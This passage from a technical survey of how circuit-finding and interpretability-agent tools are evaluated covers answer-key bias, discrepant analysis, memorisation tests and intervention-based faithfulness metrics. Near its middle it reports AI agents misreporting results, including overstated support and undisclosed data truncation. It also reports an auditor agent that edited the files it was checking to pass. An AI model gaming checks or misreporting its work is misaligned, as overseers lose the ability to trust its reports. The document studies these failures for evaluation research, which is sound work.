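| AND | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
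| ADDER | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Ablating parts of a normal run therefore finds the inputs of AND and ADDER gates, while restoring parts of a corrupted run finds those of OR and ADDER gates. Most tools only ablate. According to the team's analysis, this means a search like ACDC finds only some of the inputs to an OR gate, as it did in the tiny transformer. Edge attribution patching finds none of them, because it scores each edge with all the others in place.

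The team ran three tools on IOI in GPT-2 Small, once by ablation and once by restoring, and sorted the edges by which search had found them. They labeled edges found only by ablation as AND inputs, those found only by restoring as OR inputs, and those found by both as ADDER inputs. They then removed one or two edges of the same type from the same component and measured the KL divergence. Removing one OR edge had little effect. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. These results support the sorting, but the method mislabels some ADDER edges as AND or OR edges unless the two searches return about the same number of edges.

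A tool that searches in both directions will tend to report OR inputs that are missing from an answer key based on ablation, and these will count as errors. Even ACDC, which mostly repeats what people did, can lose points. If people kept one input of an OR gate and ACDC keeps the other, ACDC is marked down for one extra component and one missing component, although each found half of the same gate.

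### Extra components that people followed up

In the ACDC study, the clearest case of a confirmed extra component is Docstring head 1.0, which Heimersheim and Janiak also added later to improve performance. They had not worked out how it connected to the other heads, and ACDC's output placed it in the circuit. The confirmation is not fully independent, since Heimersheim worked on both studies, but two different observations support including the head.

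The same ACDC run and the original list of eight heads agreed on five others (0.5, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6). ACDC left out the remaining three heads on the list. Two of these, 0.2 and 0.4, are also left out of the answer key as irrelevant. The third, 1.2, is a supporting head that people considered non-essential, and ACDC found it at a lower threshold. Follow-up work therefore supported ACDC on three of the four disagreements.

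The pronoun circuit gives weaker evidence of the same kind, because there was no published circuit to compare it with. The researchers gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which the model continues with "he". In ACDC's output, information about the name reaches the prediction through the word "is", which few people would have guessed. The main path used five attention heads, and when the researchers ran the model normally, these heads attended where the path required. For example, heads 4.3 and 6.0 attended from "is" back to the name, and two later heads attended to "is". Path patching also supported the circuit, but it shares many assumptions with ACDC, and attention patterns alone can't show that the model uses the information.

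That leaves one extra component with outside support, one newly found path that passed some checks, and several heads from the IOI run that have no reported follow-up. These cases show that a tool can be right when the published circuit is incomplete, but not how often this happens, because researchers are more likely to follow up a component that already looks promising.

### Scoring against an imperfect key

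A simple calculation shows how much an imperfect key can distort a score. Suppose a model has 1000 edges and its true mechanism uses 100 of them. People publish a circuit with 90 edges, of which 80 are real and 10 are mistakes. Three tools then search the model. The first finds exactly the 100 real edges, the second copies the human list, and the third finds the 80 real edges that people had found and adds 20 wrong ones. Besides precision, the table gives recall, which is another name for the true positive rate:

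| Tool | Precision by the key | Recall by the key | True precision | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the true mechanism | 80% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Copies the human list | 100% | 100% | 89% | 80% |
| Finds 80 real and 20 wrong edges | 80% | 89% | 80% | 80% |

The copying tool scores higher than the perfect one. More worryingly, the perfect tool and the third tool get the same score, because each reports 20 edges that the key lacks and omits the 10 that people included by mistake. No score that depends only on overlap with the key can distinguish these two tools, so someone has to check whether the extra edges are real.

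Biologists face the same problem when they use programs to predict what proteins do. Databases list each protein's known functions, but many functions are still unknown. *Phylogenetic Profiling* describes the "open world assumption", under which a missing entry is not evidence that the protein lacks the function. Counting every prediction outside the database as a false positive therefore biases the results. The same caution applies to an answer key for a circuit, where people can also disagree about what counts as a part.

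### Checking only the disagreements

Testing the extra and missing components and correcting the key may bias the score in the tool's favour. Medical researchers tried something similar in the 1990s, when new DNA tests for chlamydia could detect infections that the older method, growing the bacteria in cell culture, had missed. Scoring the new tests against culture counted these correct detections as errors. Researchers therefore ran another test on the specimens for which the two methods disagreed and corrected the results, a practice called *discrepant analysis*. Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that this makes the new test look more accurate than it is, even when the extra test is perfect.

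The reason is that two tests can agree and both be wrong. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the US agency that regulates medical devices, gives an example with 220 people:

| New test | Older test | People | Have the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
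| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

The two tests agree on 211 people, or 95.9%. A perfect third test on the other nine would match the new test eight times, and correcting the old test's results for those eight people would raise the agreement to 99.5%. In the corrected data, the new test appears to find 45 of 46 cases (98%), but it actually finds 44 of 51 (86%). Most of the gap comes from six people whose condition both tests missed and whom nobody retested because the tests agreed.

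Rechecking only the disagreements with a third test can raise the apparent agreement but never lower it. The FDA points out that even a coin flip in place of that test would raise apparent agreement.

In the example with 1000 edges, a perfect check of the disagreements between the third tool and the key would reject the tool's 20 extra edges and remove the key's 10 wrong edges. The tool's measured recall would then rise from 89% to 100%. Its true recall is only 80%, but the check would miss the 20 real edges that both the tool and the key lack. The copying tool would keep its perfect score because it has no disagreements with the key to check.

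The Docstring comparison has the same weakness. ACDC reported six heads, five of which were among the eight that people had found. If researchers add head 1.0 to the human list and remove 0.2 and 0.4, the list has seven heads, and all six of ACDC's are on it. Each correction is reasonable. But the five original matches and the heads that neither side had picked didn't get the same scrutiny, so the improved figures may be too high.

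Discrepant analysis has some defenders. *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (1998) calculated that, for DNA tests of chlamydia, the bias in specificity (the proportion of uninfected people who test negative) was small and generally less than when researchers relied on culture alone. The estimate of sensitivity (the proportion of infected people who test positive) was much less reliable, because it depended heavily on whether culture ever gives a false positive. The FDA accepts that retesting the disagreements with a trustworthy test can show which of two methods is right more often, but not by how much. Similarly, following up the extra components in a circuit could show that a tool has improved on the human analysis, but not how accurate the tool is.

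The check also has to be independent of the tool. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* reviews studies in which researchers settled disagreements about a DNA-based test with other DNA-based tests. Those checks targeted different stretches of DNA but used the same basic technique as the new test, so they would probably favour it. A researcher who confirms ACDC's extra heads by resampling ablation on the same 50 sentences has a similar problem, because any head that ACDC kept has already passed almost the same test.

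Some medical researchers now retest disagreements without changing the scores. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes 86 disagreements between a new test and an existing one. A third test matched the new one in 55 cases and the existing one in 31, but the researchers didn't reclassify any result, because the third test had its own limits and they had used it only on disagreements. Studies of circuit tools could likewise publish the original recovery score next to any follow-up results.

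### A blind follow-up test

A fair follow-up has to test some of the agreements as well. The FDA recommends retesting either a random sample of everyone, or all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, and then adjusting the calculation for how the sample was drawn. For a circuit, this suggests the following procedure:

1. Fix the tool's settings, its output and the answer key before testing anything.
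2. Sort all components into four groups: *matched* (in both lists), *extra* (only in the tool's), *missed* (only in the key) and *neither*. Draw a random sample from each group, or take the whole group if it is small.
3. Mix the samples and hide which group each component came from.
4. Run the same interventions on every component, using new prompts. Ablate it in a normal run, restore it in a corrupted one, and repeat the ablation with other components removed.
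5. Apply a criterion chosen in advance that counts changes in either direction, so that negative heads can pass.
6. Reveal the groups and scale up the results to the size of each one.

Protein researchers already use a version of the first step. *An expanded evaluation of protein function prediction methods* describes a competition in which teams predicted protein functions that nobody had yet established by experiment. The organisers then waited for new experimental results and scored the predictions against them, so no team could adjust its method to fit the answers.

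Hiding the groups matters a lot when people interpret the results, and less when a program runs the ablations and applies the criterion. Someone who knows which heads belong to the published circuit may keep studying one of them until they find a function for it, but give up on an extra head after one unclear result.

In the example with 1000 edges, the third tool leaves 890 edges in the "neither" group, 20 of them real. Testing one in ten of these should find about two real edges, which scales up to 20 and gives the correct recall of 80%. If the sample contains one or three instead, the estimate becomes 89% or 73%, so a large sample is worth the extra testing. The criterion must also be strict. If 2% of unneeded edges pass by mistake, the "neither" group would contribute about 17 false discoveries, nearly as many as the real edges in it.

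Researchers wouldn't need to sample attention heads in GPT-2 Small, which has only 144 heads and 10,296 pairs of heads. Testing every pair once would take fewer runs than the 19,940 that ACDC's longest search took in Khadka's comparison. Testing pairs would reveal simple OR gates and many backup heads, but not cases like the three name movers, where a researcher may have to remove several heads before the backups matter.

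In medicine, this procedure relies on a reference standard, the accepted best way to tell who has the condition, but circuit research has no such standard for GPT-2 Small. Even a perfectly blind follow-up can show only which components matter under the chosen interventions, and researchers who choose different interventions may reach different conclusions about 9.2 and 11.11.

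## Language-model agents that may remember the answer

ACDC is a search algorithm that returns a list of edges, so it can't have learned the IOI circuit from the published paper. Some newer tools are language models that design experiments on another model and then explain in words what its components do. Researchers score such a tool by comparing its explanation with the one people published, which the language model may have been trained on.

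Haklay, Prakash and colleagues studied this problem in detail in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026). They built an agent that seemed to do well when compared with published analyses, then looked into why.

### The agent and its judge

The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1, a model that Anthropic released in 2025. It doesn't search for the circuit. The researchers give it the published components and 20 prompts from the task, and it has to work out what each component does. For one component at a time, the agent

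1. reads the results of its last experiments;
2. writes several hypotheses that could explain them;
3. chooses new experiments, often on prompts it has written itself;
4. repeats these steps until it settles on a short description.

The agent mainly used attention patterns, patching and the *logit lens*, which converts a component's output directly into probabilities for the next token. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component. Claude then used the descriptions to group components with the same function, without running more experiments.

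The team tested the agent on the six published analyses listed earlier, from IOI in GPT-2 Small to tracking items in boxes in LLaMA-7B. In each one, people had sorted the components into between two and seven groups and described what each group does. A second language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, acted as judge. It read one of the agent's explanations and picked the human description that fitted it best. The team calculated three scores:

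| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Component functionality | Share of components whose explanation the judge matches to the right human group |
| Cluster functionality | Share of each cluster's components that belong to the human group the judge picks for it, averaged over clusters |
| Component assignment | Share of components in the right place under the best one-to-one pairing of clusters with human groups, with no judge |

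Suppose the agent puts heads 9.6 and 9.9 in one cluster and 10.0, 10.7 and 11.10 in another. The human analysis classes 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as name movers, and 10.7 and 11.10 as negative name movers. The best pairing of clusters with human groups places four of the five heads correctly, so component assignment is 80%. If the judge also matches the clusters to those groups, cluster functionality is the average of 2/2 and 2/3, or 83%. If the judge labels both clusters as name movers, cluster functionality falls to the average of 2/2 and 1/3, or 67%, while component assignment stays at 80%.

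The judge has to pick one of the human descriptions, so high scores are easier to get on some tasks than on others. Greater-Than has only two groups, and one of them contains 8 of the 12 components, so a judge that always picked that group would give a component score of 67%. Always picking the largest group would give 63% on the box task, where that group has 40 of the 64 heads, but only 22% on IOI in GPT-2 Small.

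### A tie with a single pass

Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a much simpler baseline. For the baseline, they ran a fixed set of experiments on ten prompts, gave Claude all the results, and asked for an explanation in a single pass. Neither system consistently matched the human analyses, but both came fairly close, and the agent did about as well as the baseline.

This is surprising because only the agent could test its ideas. On IOI, for example, it tried sentences in which a company sends a proposal to a client, to see whether a head responds only to people. Such experiments may have added little, or they may have improved the explanations in ways that comparing conclusions can't detect. Claude may also have known enough about the tasks to do well without the experiments.

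Other studies score explanations by testing them instead of comparing them with a published answer, but they don't settle whether experiments help. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent explain features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They used seven metrics, such as how well an explanation predicts which texts activate the feature. A refined explanation ranked above the original one-shot explanation for 64% to 83% of features, depending on which language model wrote the explanations. But the agent refined each explanation up to four times. If the original and four refined explanations were all equally good, a refined one would rank first 80% of the time by chance, so these results are weak evidence that refinement helps.

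A similar agent, in the post *automating interpretability with agents*, only matched the scores of a simpler tool. Human experts scored below both. Either the experts wrote worse explanations or the scores measure something other than the quality of an explanation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports no clear gain from giving interpretability agents access to current tools for reading a model's internals.

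### When the published explanation is doubtful

Some disagreements between the agent and the published analyses may come from errors in the analyses. In the IOI circuit of Pythia-160M, people had labelled head 2.6 a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples of ordinary text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The original label described the head's role in IOI, so its behaviour on other text doesn't prove the label wrong. But an agent that accurately reported the mixed behaviour could lose a point for disagreeing with the label.

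The box task has a larger problem of this kind. People had described 40 heads as "value fetchers", which find the item in the box that the prompt asks about and copy it. On 500 prompts, 28 of the 40 attended most to the correct item less than half the time, and head 14.13 attended most to it on only 2% of prompts. The logit lens on head 24.5 gave a wrong item from the prompt as the top prediction 66% of the time. The patching results fit the published description better. Replacing a head's output rarely raised the probability of the right item, so few of these heads seem to work against the answer. Still, the description is probably too simple to cover all 40 heads.

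The judge can also accept an explanation that is partly wrong. In one run, the agent explained that head 9.9 finds the person who isn't doing the giving and promotes that name. In the human account, the S-inhibition heads identify the name to avoid, and 9.9 copies the name that remains. With only six descriptions to choose from, a judge would probably still match the agent's explanation to the name movers, even though that explanation attributes the S-inhibition heads' role to 9.9.

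### What the models already knew

To test for memorisation, Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to list everything it knew about the IOI circuit, without experiments or web access. In the response they print, Claude assigns the correct roles to 16 of the 18 heads in the answer key. It omits the two negative name movers and wrongly adds two heads to the duplicate-token group. Claude could therefore have recovered 89% of this key without access to GPT-2 Small.

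GPT-5, the judge, recalled less. It put six of the 18 heads in the right group but got the function of one of them backwards. It wrote that head 10.7 lowers the score of the wrong name, but the head lowers the score of the right one.

The agent's ordinary output gave little sign that Claude could recite most of the answer. Claude didn't mention recognising IOI, most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms, and it made mistakes. One clue came from the one-shot system, which used the paper's term "name mover" for head 9.9.

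An agent can also guess an answer it hasn't memorised. When the team asked about the box circuit, Claude said every time that it didn't recognise it, but often gave an outline similar to the published one. In one answer, late heads attend to the place where the prompt mentions the right box and copy the item, which is roughly the role attributed to value fetchers. Claude suggested that such heads are typically in layers 8 to 11, while the published ones are in layers 14 to 29. A judge that compares only functions would miss this error.

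An agent that is bad at analysing circuits can still match the published analysis by remembering or guessing the answer. This problem may grow, because Haklay and colleagues list the components and roles for all six tasks in their paper, and newer models may have trained on it.

### Replacing the evidence with noise

The team next tested whether Claude was using the experimental results at all. They shuffled the output of each tool and mixed it with the real output:

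result shown to Claude = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 Claude receives the real results, and at α = 1 it receives only noise. For the logit lens, the team made the noise by shuffling the probabilities among the tokens. Suppose the real result gives "John" a probability of 0.9 and every other token almost nothing. The shuffle usually moves the 0.9 to an unrelated token. At α = 0.5, "John" and the unrelated token each have about 0.45. At α = 0.7, "John" has 0.27 and the other token 0.63.

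On IOI, the accuracy of both systems changed little at lower noise levels and fell clearly once α exceeded 0.7. Memorisation therefore can't explain the whole score, because noise would have made no difference if Claude had recited the published roles whatever the results were.

Memory could still partly explain the stable scores at moderate noise, since the agent may have used it to fill in what the noise hid. But the real pattern may also have remained visible. "John" is still the second most likely token in the example at α = 0.7, and a similar result across many prompts would stand out.

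The drop at high noise is ambiguous too. The agent was instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it may have set aside what it remembered when the results contradicted it. With clean results, memory could still have helped it choose the right interpretation. A useful comparison would add the same noise to a circuit of similar difficulty that Claude doesn't know. If accuracy fell at a lower noise level there than on IOI, memory would be a likely reason.

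### A score based on swapping weights

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no human explanation. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The score uses this idea to check whether the agent has grouped similar heads together:

1. Take two heads and swap the weights that determine where they attend (the query and key weights). Run the model on 40 prompts and measure how much its predictions change.
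2. Restore the model, swap the weights that determine what the heads copy (the value and output weights), and measure the change again.
3. Average the two changes to get the distance between the heads, and repeat for every pair.
4. For each head, calculate a, its average distance from the other heads in its cluster, and b, its average distance from the heads in the nearest other cluster.
5. Average (b − a) / max(a, b) over all heads. This is the *silhouette score*, which runs from −1 to 1.

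The measure of change in the first two steps is the Jensen–Shannon distance. If P is the model's original distribution over next tokens, Q the distribution after the swap, and M the average of the two, then

distance = √( ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) ).

A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 scores 0.5, because it is twice as far from the nearest other cluster as from its own. If the two distances were swapped, it would score −0.5.

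In the table, the figures for the agent and the one-shot system are averages over runs. The last column shows the rank correlation between a clustering's silhouette score and its component assignment score, which measures agreement with the human groups.

| Task | Human groups | Agent | One-shot | Random groups | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.28 | 0.74 |
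| IOI, Pythia-160M | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.24 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.18 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.28 | 0.32 |
| Items in boxes | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.24 | 0.38 |

On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the agent's clusters are much better than random ones but clearly worse than the human groups. On acronyms, however, the best run of each system scored higher than the human groups, at 0.30 compared with 0.16.

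The team uses the correlations as evidence that the score captures something real, which again makes the human analyses the standard. For IOI in Pythia-160M, the correlation is close to zero, and we can't tell from it whether the score fails there or the human groups are poor. That circuit also contains the doubtful previous-token head.

The score has other gaps. Swapping two heads that barely affect the output will change little, even if the heads do quite different things. The score also ignores the explanations, so a tight cluster with a wrong description scores as well as one with a right description. It also can't detect memorisation, because an agent that recited the human groups would get the human score. It is more useful for choosing between several runs of an agent when there is no known answer to compare them with. Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

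### Keeping the answer from the agent

Researchers have several ways to reduce the effect of memory, but most of them do little about guessing:

| Safeguard | Against a remembered answer | Against an informed guess |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model what it recalls before the test | Catches open recall, but a denial proves little | Shows how close a guess can get |
| Renumber the heads | Catches memory of which head does what | Little help |
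| Use a circuit published after the model's training data ends | Strong, until newer models have read about it | Little help |
| Keep a new human analysis secret | Strong while it stays secret | Little help |
| Audit the agent's code and evidence | Catches conclusions that the evidence doesn't support | The same |

A researcher can renumber the heads within a layer without changing the model's output, because those heads work in parallel. If the name mover head 9.9 becomes 9.2, an agent that relies on memory may call the new 9.9 a name mover. But the agent would still recognize the IOI task from the prompts and know to look for name movers.

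The same concern arises in research on cause and effect, where language models try to infer how the variables in a well-known test network are connected. A model may recognise the network even after the variables are renamed. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) therefore used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate how easily someone could identify each network from the renamed variables and their descriptions. These ratings are an informed opinion and don't measure what the tested models remembered.

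Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested their agent, HYVE, mostly on planted mechanisms and left out two IOI tasks because of memorisation. For a test on an ordinary model, they chose a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. The paper on this circuit came out after the reported training cutoffs of the language models they used. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent explained eight of the ten components correctly and the other two partly. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it explained only one correctly and got seven wrong. Memory of the paper is unlikely to explain the result with Claude, though a model may still guess how another model would add numbers.

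Khan and colleagues also judged explanations of their planted mechanisms more carefully. Two language models scored each explanation separately, and the team kept the lower score. People who didn't know which model had written an explanation then scored a sample. On component descriptions, the people and the automated judges agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. This was close to the 0.83 between two people.

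In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) had agents search a dictionary of 131,072 features from Gemma-2-9B for the one that best represents a concept, such as Portuguese text. They turned off network access and withheld the features experts had chosen, along with the test texts, until each agent had submitted its answer. The best agent scored 65.8, compared with 85.6 for the experts' features. The agents sometimes misread their own results. For Portuguese, Claude Opus 5 submitted a feature that had responded more strongly to an English sentence (4.50) than to a Portuguese one (3.81).

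The experts' features came from Neuronpedia, a public website, so the models could have seen some of them in training. This matters less than it would for IOI, because Tan and colleagues scored each feature by how it behaved on the test texts and how well it steered the model's output, not by whether it matched the experts' choice. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) also didn't use a published text as the standard. They had a language model sort parts of a circuit into groups, which scored as well as groups made by people on automated measures of interpretability.

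Blocking access to a paper is a weaker safeguard, because a model may still remember the paper from training. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, asked agents to reproduce 16 recent interpretability papers without opening the papers or their code. The agents received the claim they were supposed to reproduce, so the test shows whether an agent can design and run an experiment to check a known claim, not whether it can discover one. Three human experts and two language models graded the work. Both groups ranked the systems in the same order, but the human experts saw larger differences between them, perhaps because they noticed subtler errors in method.

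### Auditing the experiments

An agent can reach the right conclusion without running the experiments needed to support it. When Khan and colleagues gave 31 of their tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, it identified the overall task as often as their own agent did. But it ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the model it was supposed to explain.

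In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that looks for such problems by checking a study's plan, code, data and report against each other. It reruns the code, and a fresh session tries to reproduce the results without seeing the report. Another agent then compares the two sets of results and looks for claims that came from outside the study. The team tested the system on 30 interpretability projects, 20 produced by agents and ten by people.

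One of the 20 projects was a replication of the IOI analysis. The research agent reported that its work "strongly supports" the published hypothesis, but its circuit's logit difference was −4.2% of the full model's, so the circuit gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the right one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion. A judge that read only the conclusion would have counted this as a successful replication. In another project, on acronyms, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66, while the auditor got 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so.

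The auditor agreed with human reviewers on more than 80% of the checks and caught 67 of the 87 failures they had found. It also reported 51 that they had missed. When it could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing on yes/no checks.

Some of the 51 additional failures may be false alarms, because the auditor ran three times and the team counted a failure if any run reported it. The human check was also fairly limited, because each project had only one reviewer, who was also an author of the paper. In early runs, the auditor sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass, until the team restricted its access.

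An audit of this kind can show that an agent ran its experiments and reported them honestly, but not that they were the right experiments. Interventions that were actually run can still seem to support a wrong account, as they did for the group-multiplication networks.

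## Testing a circuit by intervention

Recovery scores need a published circuit, and the behaviours people most want to study don't have one. Tests by intervention can measure the faithfulness of any circuit a tool returns, even when there is no published circuit to compare it with. But even a perfectly faithful circuit can lack parts that the model uses.

### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues therefore also tested the IOI circuit for completeness and minimality. Write M for the full model, C for the circuit, F for the average logit difference, and C \ K for the circuit with a set of parts K ablated. A circuit is *complete* if it still behaves like the model when both lose the same parts, so that

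|F(M \ K) − F(C \ K)| is small for every set K of parts in the circuit.

A circuit is *minimal* if each of its parts v matters, at least once some other parts are gone:

|F(C \ K) − F(C \ (K ∪ {v}))| is large for at least one set K.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so instead of trying them all, the team searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model very differently, and found some.

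A small invented model shows how a circuit can meet one criterion and fail another. It has four parts, a, b, c and d, each worth 1 when it works and 0 when ablated. The model's logit difference is 3 × max(a, b) + d, so a and b are redundant paths and c does nothing. The full model scores 4.

| Circuit | Score alone | Largest gap from the model when both lose the same parts | Parts that change nothing when removed alone |
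|---|---|---|---|
| a, d | 4 | 3 | None |
| a, b, d | 4 | 0 | a, b |
| a, b, c, d | 4 | 0 | a, b, c |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful. The circuit of a and d is incomplete, because removing a from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit with a score of 1 and the model with a score of 4. Adding b makes the circuit complete, but then neither a nor b seems necessary if a researcher removes one part at a time. The definition of minimality above keeps b, because b matters once a is gone, and rules out only the circuit that includes c. A test that removes only single parts takes less compute, but it would also reject b, and a tool that passed it would return an incomplete circuit.

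### Causal scrubbing

These criteria test which parts belong to a circuit. To test claims about what the parts do, Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed *causal scrubbing* in 2022. The researcher states which features of the prompt each part depends on, then replaces the part's activation with its value on another prompt that has the same features. Suppose the claim is that the S-inhibition heads pass on only which name occurs twice and where it occurs. Then it should be possible to replace their output on the John and Mary prompt with their output on a prompt that has the same names in the same places but a different shop and gift. If the swap damages the prediction, the claim is wrong or incomplete. The researcher works back from the model's output and makes every swap that the hypothesis allows. A vague hypothesis passes easily because it allows few swaps. The claim that every head uses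 the whole prompt, for example, allows none. Detailed hypotheses take a lot of computation to test, because each path through the model may need its own replacement and the number of paths grows exponentially. Conmy and colleagues describe ACDC as a search through very simple hypotheses of this kind, in which each path either matters or doesn't.

### Five tests on six circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned the criteria into statistical tests to address how large a gap between circuit and model is too large. Each test rejects its null hypothesis if the data would be very unlikely if that hypothesis were true. None of the tests requires a search through subsets of the circuit.

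| Test | Null hypothesis | To pass, the circuit needs the test to |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | On a random prompt, the circuit has a 40% to 60% chance of scoring above the full model | Keep the null |
| Independence | After ablation of the circuit, the score of what remains is unrelated to the full model's score | Keep the null |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge does, over 90% of the time | Keep the null for every edge |
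| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit at most 90% of the time | Reject the null |
| Partial necessity | Ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random circuit at most 90% of the time | Reject the null |

The minimality test needs examples of irrelevant edges, but nobody knows in advance which edges are irrelevant. Shi and colleagues therefore extended the circuit with a random path from input to output, assumed the path was useless, and measured the effect of removing one of its new edges. They did this 10,000 times for each of the two circuits in GPT-2 Small.

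The team tested IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring, and a circuit for induction in a small transformer. They also tested two circuits in transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. One program reverses a list, and the other calculates what share of the tokens are the letter x. The three stricter tests gave these results:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
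| Compiled, reversing a list | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compiled, share of x | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The compiled circuits have known mechanisms, so it is reassuring that they pass. But passing these three tests means only that the tests detected no defect, and a circuit can also pass because too few prompts were used. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real defect.

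The equivalence test counts how often a circuit outscores the model, but ignores by how much. A circuit that always scores 0.001 below the model therefore fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest passes. A circuit can also pass the minimality test without doing the task, because that test only checks for unnecessary parts. Docstring's answer key passes it despite giving the wrong name a higher logit than the right one on average.

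The two easier tests show that the published circuits are far from random. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and Docstring circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 30%. Ablating any of the four circuits did more damage than ablating random edges from outside it, but Docstring failed this test when the random edges could come from anywhere in the model.

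One result in the necessity test makes damage from ablation hard to interpret. For IOI and Greater-Than, replacing the circuit's activations with values from a corrupted prompt did more damage than replacing the whole model's. This may be because replacing everything gives the model's normal answer to the corrupted prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes activations from the two prompts. The remaining parts might then push the logit difference below zero, further from its normal value than replacing the whole model would. The pattern disappeared when the team replaced activations with zeros instead.

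The failures on minimality affect recovery scores. Shi and colleagues removed edges from the published circuits, starting with those that had the least effect. They could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of the IOI circuit with little loss of faithfulness. A tool that returned only the useful half of the Greater-Than circuit would get a true positive rate of about 50%, even though the circuit can do without all the edges it missed.

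### A network that lacks the ability

A tool should also fail when there is nothing to find. Conmy and colleagues test this without an answer key by running tools on a model with shuffled weights, which they call a *reset network*. Shuffling destroys the computation but keeps properties such as the average size of the activations. They measured the KL divergence from the original network's predictions at the points in 40 passages of web text where a pair of tokens repeats. HISP and Subnetwork Probing had some success on the reset network when used with zero ablation.

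All three tools got much closer to the original predictions when they searched the trained network than when they searched the reset one, so their results depend on the ability itself. But Subnetwork Probing had some success in the reset network, both with corrupted activations and with zeros. A search over many edges can therefore combine parts that never performed the task into a subnetwork that behaves a little like the target.

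Researchers can run this control on any behaviour, including one that nobody has analysed, but it only detects one type of error. A tool could find nothing in a scrambled network and still choose the wrong parts in a working one, where there are many more plausible candidates.

### Scoring circuits of every size

Larger circuits are usually more faithful, so comparing tools at a single size can be unfair. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, scores each tool on circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, define the faithfulness of a circuit C in this benchmark as

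f(C) = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(M) − m(∅) ),

where m is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to the corrupted prompt, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A value of 1 matches the full model.

MIB reports two summaries of the curve of f against circuit size. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. With s_j for the sizes and f_j for the faithfulness at each size, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) writes them as

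CPR = Σ (s_{j+1} − s_j) · (f_j + f_{j+1}) / 2

CMD = Σ (s_{j+1} − s_j) · (|1 − f_j| + |1 − f_{j+1}|) / 2.

CPR and CMD can rank tools in opposite orders. Suppose tool A's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 at 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges, while tool B's have 0.9, 1, 1 and 1. Over this range, A has a CPR of 1.33 and B has 0.90, so A looks better. But on CMD, where lower is better, A scores 0.43 and B scores 0.005, because A's circuits do the task much more strongly than the model does. CMD is the better choice for someone who wants to know how the model works.

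The shared task that Arad and colleagues organised in 2025 used four models and several tasks, including arithmetic and school science questions (ARC). Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. They had to upload their circuits for scoring on private test prompts, which for IOI contained new names and objects. Some of the CMD scores were:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | Harder ARC questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
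|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Edge attribution patching, averages | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
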